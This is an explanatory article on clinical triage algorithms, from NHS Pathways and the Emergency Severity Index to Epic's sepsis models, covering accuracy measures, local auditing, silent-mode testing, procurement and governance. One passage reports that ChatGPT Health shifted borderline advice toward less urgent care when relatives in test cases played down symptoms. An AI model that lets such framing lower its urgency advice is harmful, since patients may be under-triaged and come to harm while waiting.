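# Auditing and halting clinical triage algorithms: the roles of clinicians, unions and patients

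## What is a clinical triage algorithm, and what does it mean to audit or halt one?

Clinicians triage patients, or sort them by urgency, whenever more people need care than staff can see at once. A clinical triage algorithm is software that scores or sorts patients by urgency, and so affects how soon a patient sees a clinician, where, and which one. Some are fixed lists of questions, like those English phone lines have used since 2005. Others are statistical models trained on hundreds of thousands of past hospital visits. The newest are language models, which generate text and can hold a conversation about symptoms.

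Under-triage gives a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants, and the patient may get worse while waiting. Over-triage gives a patient too high an urgency, so somebody else waits instead. Both errors were common before triage software. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) cites studies in which people using the main American triage scale chose the right level 59% of the time.

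### At home and on the phone

A hypothetical 70-year-old man has a cough and has had a fever for two days, and on Sunday evening he feels worse. He could encounter one of the tools below at every step of his care, though probably no health system uses all of them.

A patient might start with an online symptom checker, such as NHS 111 online, which England's National Health Service (NHS) runs. The site handles one symptom at a time, so the patient picks the most bothersome from about 120 topics. They then answer questions until the site recommends, for example, an emergency department, a pharmacist or care at home. Patients cannot request a call from a nurse, which the site offers only if their answers indicate the need for one. The checker is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question and people wrote every route in advance.

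The NHS 111 phone line runs on the same system, NHS Pathways. A trained adviser without a clinical qualification answers the call and reads the questions from a screen. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the adviser first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and a serious enough answer triggers an ambulance with no further questions. Otherwise, the adviser uses a body map and asks a longer series of questions about the main symptom. The questions go from the most dangerous possibilities to the least, so a long call generally means a milder problem. A clinician can take over when a call becomes too complex. The Royal College of General Practitioners, in *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, puts the volume at over 15 million calls a year.

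Language models are now entering both of these steps. Symptomate, a free public website, lets users choose between a structured questionnaire and a language-model chat, and *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions across the two. Both assign the user one of five levels, from self-care to an ambulance. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, does not follow a decision tree of this kind, and its advice can change with how someone describes the situation. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each. When relatives or friends in the case played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent for phone calls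 to all eight of its locations. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

### At the triage desk: the Emergency Severity Index

Suppose the man goes to an American emergency department. There a triage nurse will almost certainly place him on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5, the least. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns it, 94% of US emergency departments use the index. It is itself an algorithm, though one that needs no computer. The nurse works through four questions in order:

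1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and a chest X-ray as two, and tablets or crutches as none.
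4. Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The invented patient talks clearly and is not in great distress. He will need blood tests and an X-ray, which would put him at level 3. But his pulse is 112 and he is taking 24 breaths a minute, so the fourth question requires the nurse to consider level 2. The index leaves the choice to the nurse, and the choice may affect how long he waits. More than half of American patients are assigned to level 3, which the review *Machine learning and artificial intelligence* associates with prolonged waiting. Unlike the Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales, the ESI does not set a maximum wait for each level.

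KATE, a product of the company Mednition, checks the triage level a nurse assigns. The nurse enters the usual information, and the software works out its own level from the same record and the patient's history, then alerts the nurse if a different level may fit better. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* describes its use at a Massachusetts hospital group, where a nurse saw such an alert on the first day and corrected the level.

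*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* describes how Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) built KATE from 166,175 visits to two hospitals. Their software extracts clinical terms from the nurse's free text, distinguishing "chest pain" from "denies chest pain", and adds age, vital signs and how the patient arrived. A sequence of decision trees, each fitted to the mistakes of the ones before it, then predicts the ESI level. Because the past levels were unreliable, clinicians on the study team reviewed 19,652 records where the model and the nurse disagreed, and changed the level in 11,682 of them. On 729 test records, KATE matched the clinicians' agreed level 75.9% of the time, against 59.8% for the nurses. Mednition paid for the work, and the study's own clinicians supplied both the corrections and the test answers. The score therefore measures agreement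 with one team's reading of the ESI and does not take patient outcomes into account.

A different design avoids that dependence. The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) predicts three outcomes: death in hospital or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of either of the first two is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the probability of admission. An auditor can check these predictions against what happened to the patients.

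### In the waiting room and on the ward

The man is now a level 3 patient in a full waiting room. Conventional triage happens once, on arrival, and patients in the waiting room "are not under rigorous clinical observation", according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Westmead Hospital pilots new tool to identify sepsis risk in EDs* (2022). Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can develop while they wait. Many hospitals use a fixed rule to detect it, which triggers an alert when a few signs, such as temperature and pulse, cross set limits. Western Sydney has a machine-learned score, SAFE-WAIT, which sorts waiting patients by their risk of sepsis. *Evaluation of a real time machine learning sepsis risk algorithm* compares it with the standard rule-based alert, using records in which 104,904 patients received a SAFE-WAIT category.

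Software goes on scoring a patient after the hospital admits him to a ward. A ward alert is still triage, even though he already has a bed and a nurse, because few staff can respond to a deteriorating patient and the alert changes whom they look at first. Duke's Sepsis Watch, which the hospital first used for patients in the emergency department, is an example. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes its model, which follows adults from arrival in the emergency department through admission and updates their risk scores every hour. Every patient first appears on a page titled "Triage". A rapid response nurse, who also has duties across the rest of the hospital, works through coloured cards, black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis and red for those at high risk, then phones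 the emergency doctor about them. No patient moves to the treatment list until the doctor agrees. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), one doctor said that every such call was "completely disruptive to workflow". A false alarm therefore takes up the emergency department's time, even when nobody receives a wrong treatment.

### Measuring the errors

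Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department and 50 are critically ill. A triage algorithm flags 120 people, of whom 40 are critically ill. Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom the algorithm flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are critically ill, here 40 of 120, or 33%. The algorithm misses 10 critically ill patients and raises 80 false alarms.

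These figures depend on the alert threshold, the score at or above which the software notifies staff or changes a patient's priority. The hospital can move it. With invented but plausible numbers, the same tool on the same day might perform like this:

| Alert threshold | Flagged | Critically ill among them | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
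| Higher | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| As installed | 120 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 80% | 33% |
| Lower | 250 | 47 | 3 | 203 | 94% | 19% |

Lowering the threshold finds seven more critically ill patients but raises 123 more false alarms, about 18 for each patient found. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many alarms staff can answer before they stop answering properly, and it can't be decided from statistics alone. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, modelled the same trade-off for AI-assisted triage in general. Under their assumptions, it would mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 more false alarms. A tool can also both miss many ill patients and raise many false alarms. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that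 the widely used Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in an independent test.

Positive predictive value is also lower where the condition is rarer. If the invented tool were used in a unit where only 10 in 1,000 patients are critically ill, with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among the other patients, it would flag about 91 people to find 8. Its positive predictive value would drop from 33% to 9%, even though the software had not changed.

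Developers often advertise a single number instead, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, each of the 50 critically ill patients can be paired with each of the 950 others, which makes 47,500 pairs. If the critically ill patient has the higher score in about 44,000 of them, the AUC is 0.93. The AUC takes no account of the threshold, so it is 0.93 in every row of the table, including the one where 20 critically ill patients go unnoticed. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that evaluation should go beyond the AUC and focus on whether an alert changes care safely, e.g. through faster antibiotics without an unmanageable number of alarms.

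Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to be critically ill. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the ranking of patients and the AUC would not change, but far fewer patients would reach the alert threshold.

All of this assumes agreement on who was critically ill or which urgency level was right, and researchers do not always agree. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four real-world studies that met their criteria, and the three they could pool each defined safe triage differently. One counted under-triage only where a missed urgent case could have led to harm, which will give a lower rate than counting every disagreement.

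### What an audit is

An audit is a structured check, done once or repeatedly, of an algorithm's accuracy, its use (what staff do with the output) and its effects (what happens to patients as a result). The measures above cover only accuracy.

Missed patients are harder to find than false alarms. Staff in the example see all 80 false alarms and will complain about them. The 10 missed patients are among the 880 people for whom the screen showed no alert. Finding them requires checking what happened to those 880, so an audit that reviews only the alerts will miss them.

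A hospital can first check an algorithm in silent mode, before any patient is exposed to its mistakes. The algorithm runs on live patient data, but staff do not see its output. Duke tested Sepsis Watch this way, and western Sydney did the same with SAFE-WAIT in *Evaluating the Utility of a Clinical Sepsis AI Tool*. In Queensland, Lane, Gane and colleagues ran a sepsis algorithm silently on near-live data ahead of a pilot planned for late 2026, in which a "sentinel nurse" will assess each alert before it reaches the bedside. Silent mode tests the algorithm's accuracy but not how staff will respond to it. A good result can also stop being valid if the data the model receives no longer matches the data it was built on, a problem called dataset shift.

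### From override to withdrawal

When an algorithm performs badly, the possible responses run from one patient to the whole institution.

The narrowest form of halt is an override, a clinician's decision to act against the algorithm's output for one patient. Levin and colleagues describe nurses as free to choose a level other than the recommended one, and a Duke doctor who tells the Sepsis Watch nurse that a patient does not have sepsis is also overriding the algorithm. An override takes effect at once, but it protects only a patient whose clinician has noticed that something is wrong. Automation bias makes overrides less likely, because people tend to accept a machine's output when their own judgement would have been better. It is also easier to dismiss a false alarm than to act when the algorithm has raised no alarm.

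Changing the alert threshold affects every patient the tool scores. This works for a tool that ranks patients well but alerts too often or too rarely. If the tool ranks patients poorly, a new threshold only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

Restriction means using the tool for some patients or units but not others. The hospital system in *Alert to Action* kept its sepsis algorithm out of the emergency department from the start because the data available at triage were too limited for an accurate score. It gave nurses there a short questionnaire instead. A hospital can also restrict a tool later, once an audit finds that it works in one place but fails in another.

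Suspending an algorithm means switching it off for a whole unit or hospital, with the option of restarting it. The University of Michigan's hospital suspended a sepsis alert in 2020. In the invented department, suspension would end the 80 false alarms and the 40 correct flags, so staff would need another way to find those 40 patients from the first hour. Withdrawing an algorithm means removing it from use permanently. This can apply to one part of a larger system. For example, NHS Pathways listed its Senior Clinician Module for retirement in late 2021 while its other products continued.

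Different people hold these powers. Individual nurses and doctors can override the algorithm for a single patient. Most decisions that affect more than one patient fall to a governance committee, the hospital body that approves, monitors and can suspend algorithms. The vendor can alter or retire the product. Unions can press an employer over how it introduces and uses a tool. UMass Memorial brought in union representatives early, when there were fears that KATE would be used to punish staff. Patients can complain or look for another way into care, though NHS 111 online has no button for requesting a call back from a nurse. Regulators can set conditions on software that counts as a medical device. NHS Pathways counts as one, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, whereas Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as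 decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

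## How does a health system decide whether to buy one?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals with predictive software use models from the company that supplies their electronic records. These hospitals may be able to acquire a clinical triage algorithm by switching on a feature, without shopping for one.

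A careful hospital would take six steps: state the clinical problem, read the vendor's evidence, test the tool on the hospital's own past records, run it in silent mode, pilot it in one unit, and approve or reject it. The hospital can reject the tool at any step, and doing so early costs the least.

### The clinical problem and the vendor's evidence

The clinicians who would receive the alerts are best placed to say which patients come to harm now, how often, and what staff would do differently after a warning. Writing for five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that developers commonly build what the available data allow, whether or not clinicians need it. Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026) want clinicians to take part in procurement. Their framework for European hospitals,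 *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, also gives employee representatives a role, so a union may review the tool before purchase. Department leaders have good reason to refuse the purchase if nobody can name the action that would follow an alert, or if staff already catch nearly all the patients it would flag.

The hospital's data specialists should review the vendor's evidence. They need to know whose patients the tool was tested on, how the vendor defined the condition, which alert threshold it used, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test. Brady and colleagues argue that a tool whose workings are hard to inspect may need stronger evidence, such as results from several outside hospitals and real-time tests in settings like the buyer's. If the vendor offers only an AUC from its own study, the specialists can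 recommend against buying the tool or insist on a local test first.

Comparisons of rival products would help, but they are scarce. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes one at Yale Medicine, which covered six early warning systems that alert clinicians when a patient is likely to deteriorate rapidly. The six products differed greatly in performance. A supercomputer took several days to process the data, and few hospitals could repeat the work. The comparison was not wholly independent, because Dana Edelson, the doctor who described it, co-founded a company that supplied one of the six products.

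### Testing on local records: the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a local test contradicting a vendor's figures. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites a statement by Epic Systems' chief executive that the company's electronic records software serves 54% of US patients. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from data in a patient's record and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed it on records from three unnamed health care organisations, so a buyer could not tell how closely those organisations' patients resembled its own.

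In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, well below the performance Epic had reported. Michigan's hospital, which suspended the alert for a time in 2020, used a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases. These counts give the sensitivity of 33% and positive predictive value of 12% mentioned earlier.

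Even those figures overstate the model's usefulness, because staff had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients it flagged correctly. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one.

A hospital can run this kind of test before it buys a tool. Its analysts apply the tool to about a year of past records and compare the scores with what happened to every patient, including those who never triggered an alert. The governance committee then decides whether the result is good enough. It should reject the tool if, at every threshold that gives staff a manageable number of alerts, it finds few patients they would otherwise have missed.

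Another hospital's test is only a partial substitute for a local one. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the same model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, so Michigan's result may understate how well it would work in a small community hospital.

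### Why the timing of the test changes the answer

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2pm and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises and an alert appears at 2.20pm. At 2.55pm the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that counts every score before 2.55pm records this as a 35-minute warning, although the doctor had already acted on the suspicion before the alert appeared.

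Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depends on which of its scores are counted. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, counting fewer scores each time and keeping the threshold at 6.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
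|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before that point and before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues excluded the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than guessing. It flagged one in five of the patients who developed sepsis, and 95% of its alerts were for patients who did not.

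The AUC also depended on the type of order. It fell to 0.53 for scores from before the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis, but was almost unchanged, at 0.61, for scores from before staff ordered fluids. This suggests that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion.

Another possible explanation is that any model has less data early in a stay. The typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 orders when treatment began and 79 when the patient met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that left out doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the stricter test, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The shortage of early data therefore probably explains a good part of the drop, but not all of it.

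The figures of 0.87 and 0.47 are both correct. The first measures whether patients with sepsis end up with higher scores than other patients by the time they leave, and the second measures whether the scores could have given staff new information. A hospital buying an early warning tool should ask the vendor for the second measure.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model, version 2, in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it addressed earlier criticisms of the method. Epic told them that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 uses a sequence of decision trees instead of a single formula, and each hospital can train it on its own patients' data. Its inputs still include medicines that staff have given.

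Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four US health systems where staff were already receiving its alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) ran it silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, before considering whether to use it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026) did the same at Tufts Medicine's three Boston-area hospitals, but without local training. The results below all use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

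| Test | Visits or stays | Trained locally | Staff saw alerts | AUC | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly the better model. On the same patients at Wong and colleagues' four sites, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also has a much smaller timing problem. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis.

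That result has a weakness, because a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompted staff to do both could make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though sepsis rates did not change after their sites adopted version 2. The Mass General Brigham test is more reassuring, since nobody there saw the alerts. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians had recognised sepsis. But in their data, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

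The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital comparing two vendors' figures therefore has to check that both vendors used the same definition.

Tuttle and colleagues also object to giving each hospital stay a single score. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This produced the AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. But nurses receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Other hospitals had better results when they judged scores individually, with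 an AUC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.86 at Wong and colleagues' sites. The lack of local training at Tufts may explain part of the gap, and the methods also differed.

None of these three tests measured whether the alerts helped patients, but they give hospitals on version 1 a strong reason to reconsider it. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

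### Silent mode

A test on past records can mislead an analyst because staff sometimes enter a reading hours after taking it, so the test may give the model information it would not have had in time. Silent mode avoids this because the tool has only the data in the record when it runs.

The Mass General Brigham test illustrates the procedure. The team matched each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' own data fields and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in nine hospitals every 15 minutes. The team calculated how many patients the test needed, kept the model's version and settings unchanged throughout, and read 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that its computer queries identified sepsis correctly. It also recalculated the AUC every week and found no sign that accuracy was drifting.

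A silent run also shows how well the tool works in each unit. Over an eight-hour horizon, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, which might justify buying the tool for only some units. A silent run can also expose gaps in the data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, this left 30% of the sepsis cases without a reliable score before onset.

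Most usefully, the hospital can estimate the workload before staff have to take it on. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of visits at Mass General Brigham, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. About 29 of those would involve sepsis. The governance committee can take such numbers to the nurses and doctors who would have to respond. It should set the pass mark before the run begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend, and reject the tool if it falls short or if staff could not answer the alerts.

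Silent mode is easiest before a tool goes live. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Testing also takes skilled staff. Stanford's chief data scientist told KFF Health News that auditing just two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. The tests at Michigan, Mass General Brigham and Tufts suggest that large academic centres, at least, can check a model's accuracy, although Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any American health system could validate a clinical AI algorithm.

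### Pilot and approval

In a limited pilot, staff in one unit see the alerts and act on them, so the hospital can measure how often and how quickly they respond and what other work they put off. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or team meetings could sort true alarms from false ones, but this takes staff time, which the hospital should include in the algorithm's cost.

The pilot should use the same settings as the final installation, including any rule for muting repeated alerts. Many hospitals mute a tool for some hours after it alerts, to reduce interruptions for staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour mute reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Muting after an early false alarm can block a later alert that matters, and early alarms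 are common in patients who go on to develop sepsis. The unit's clinical lead should be able to end the pilot if staff stop responding to the alerts, or if answering them takes too much attention away from other patients.

The governance committee normally gives final approval, but responsibility is often spread more widely. Among the hospitals using predictive AI in Chang and colleagues' survey, 66% had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating models, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. A quarter named four accountable bodies, which may leave it unclear who can reject a tool. An approval should state the threshold, the units covered, who will monitor the tool, the date of the next audit and the results that would trigger suspension. The committee has grounds to refuse even an accurate tool if nobody has time to monitor it.

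### How many hospitals test their models

Local testing is common and growing in the United States, but it is often incomplete. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients. For all or most of their models, 71% had tested for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. Some hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%).

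These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded, usually through their chief information officer, and the survey did not measure how thorough the tests were. It also covered models for billing and scheduling as well as triage. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, hospitals using models to predict inpatient risks were more likely than others to test locally.

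Independent hospitals test least. Chang and colleagues' breakdown, which appears to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, looks like this for 2024:

| Hospitals with predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
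| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |

The share of independent hospitals that had tested for accuracy did not rise from the previous year's 44%. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that hospitals in the most deprived areas also tested less in 2023. Small and remote hospitals have the most to gain from a local test because they differ most from the large centres that publish validation studies, but they often have the fewest people to run one.

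### The Joint Commission guidance

The most prominent American attempt to standardise these steps is a partnership between the Joint Commission, which sets standards for hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission announced the partnership in June 2025, with the stated aim of spreading good practice to more than 80% of US health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). CHAI's nearly 3,000 member organisations include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, so it represents sellers as well as buyers.

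The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance on 17 September 2025. It recommends that hospitals adopt policies on local validation, monitoring and use, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and lists its other themes, including governance, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment.

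In June 2026, CHAI released more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). Hughes (2026) reported the first award that August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification covers an organisation's governance and does not assess individual products. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for checking algorithms, but a particular sepsis alert may still perform badly there.

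### What the contract has to allow

The CHAI playbooks also cover oversight of vendors, much of which depends on what the hospital negotiated before it signed. Whatever the law requires, four contract terms largely decide whether a later audit or halt is possible:

- Access to logs. The hospital needs every score with its time, the threshold and the model version, including scores for patients who never triggered an alert. Kamran and colleagues could test Epic's model because Michigan already held its scores from routine use.
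- Notice of updates. The vendor should announce changes early enough for the hospital to test them. Michigan's threshold for version 1 was 6, but version 2 reaches 60% sensitivity there at a threshold of 14, and at Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If a vendor changed the version without warning, the old threshold could produce a very different number of alerts.
- Freedom to publish results. Other hospitals learned of version 1's weaknesses because Michigan's researchers could publish them. If a contract forbids this, the next buyer may have only the vendor's figures to go on.
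- The right to switch off without penalty. The hospital should be able to suspend the tool at once, without the vendor's consent, a fee or the loss of other software. This matters most when the same company supplies the patient records, because the hospital cannot easily change vendors over one bad alert.

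## Do triage algorithms make care better or worse?

Some hospital alerts for deteriorating patients probably reduce deaths, and the evidence for them includes large randomised trials. No study has yet shown convincingly that triage software in emergency departments saves lives. Researchers have hardly measured whether the symptom checkers and chatbots that people use at home cause harm.

Most studies of triage algorithms measure only accuracy. Fewer measure whether staff act differently, for example by seeing a sick patient sooner, and only a handful measure whether patients have better outcomes. An accurate score may change nothing if nobody is free to respond or if staff already know who is ill. Staff often already knew when the first Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert.

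### How often people get triage wrong

People also make many triage mistakes. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared triage levels with the care patients went on to need in 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of the visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low only because most visitors are not seriously ill. Nurses recognised about 66% of the patients who had a high-acuity illness.

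Doctors on wards also struggle to predict who will deteriorate. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a study at Unity Health Toronto, a hospital group, in which doctors tried to predict which patients would die in hospital or need intensive care. They were right less than a third of the time.

Human error rates vary greatly with the definition of an error, so a tool's error rate means little unless the same study measured people on the same patients. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies, including one that made this comparison with 22,272 patients at a single Chinese hospital. The usual system mis-triaged 1.2% of them and the machine-learning system 0.9%, or three fewer per 1,000. The review's abstract wrongly reports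 that algorithms cut mis-triage by 0.3% to 8.9%. The 8.9% is a symptom app's under-triage rate.

Human triage is sometimes more accurate than an algorithm. *Artificial intelligence to improve patient care in emergency medicine* cites a comparison on 2,658 emergency patients, in which human triage predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.70 for ChatGPT 4.0, a model that is now several generations old.

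### Emergency departments

TriageGO, described earlier, recommends an ESI level based on predicted outcomes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits to three US emergency departments before and after each introduced the tool. The share of critical care patients identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

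Staff evidently sorted patients differently. In a follow-up, Levin and colleagues report that the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which sent more patients to fast-track areas. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, of which the researchers attribute 15.6 to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Such a large shift could easily have led nurses to miss more patients who were seriously ill, so it is reassuring that they also recognised more of the critically ill.

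However, the study had no comparison departments without the tool, so we can't rule out other causes. All three departments belong to one health system and introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital. The results also cover only triage levels and speed, so we can't tell from them whether the tool saved any lives.

Several of the researchers stand to gain from the tool. Johns Hopkins University developed it and is entitled to royalties, as are Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson. Levin and Hinson work for one subsidiary of Danaher, which sells the tool through another subsidiary and funded the follow-up. Hinson also co-wrote the 2025 study, whose lead author, Andrew Taylor, has research funding from a third Danaher subsidiary. Hospitals have a financial interest too. The three departments handled 9.6% more visits after the change, and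 revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that between $0.9 million and $12.6 million of this was extra margin, depending on how they count the costs.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger effect in Istanbul. It describes randomising 18,000 adults equally between three triage methods over 23 days in late 2024. These were the ESI, the Manchester Triage System, a scale common in Europe, and Infermedica, an AI system that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (an odds ratio of 0.39), and the complication rate was 4.42% with Infermedica and 10.25% with Manchester.

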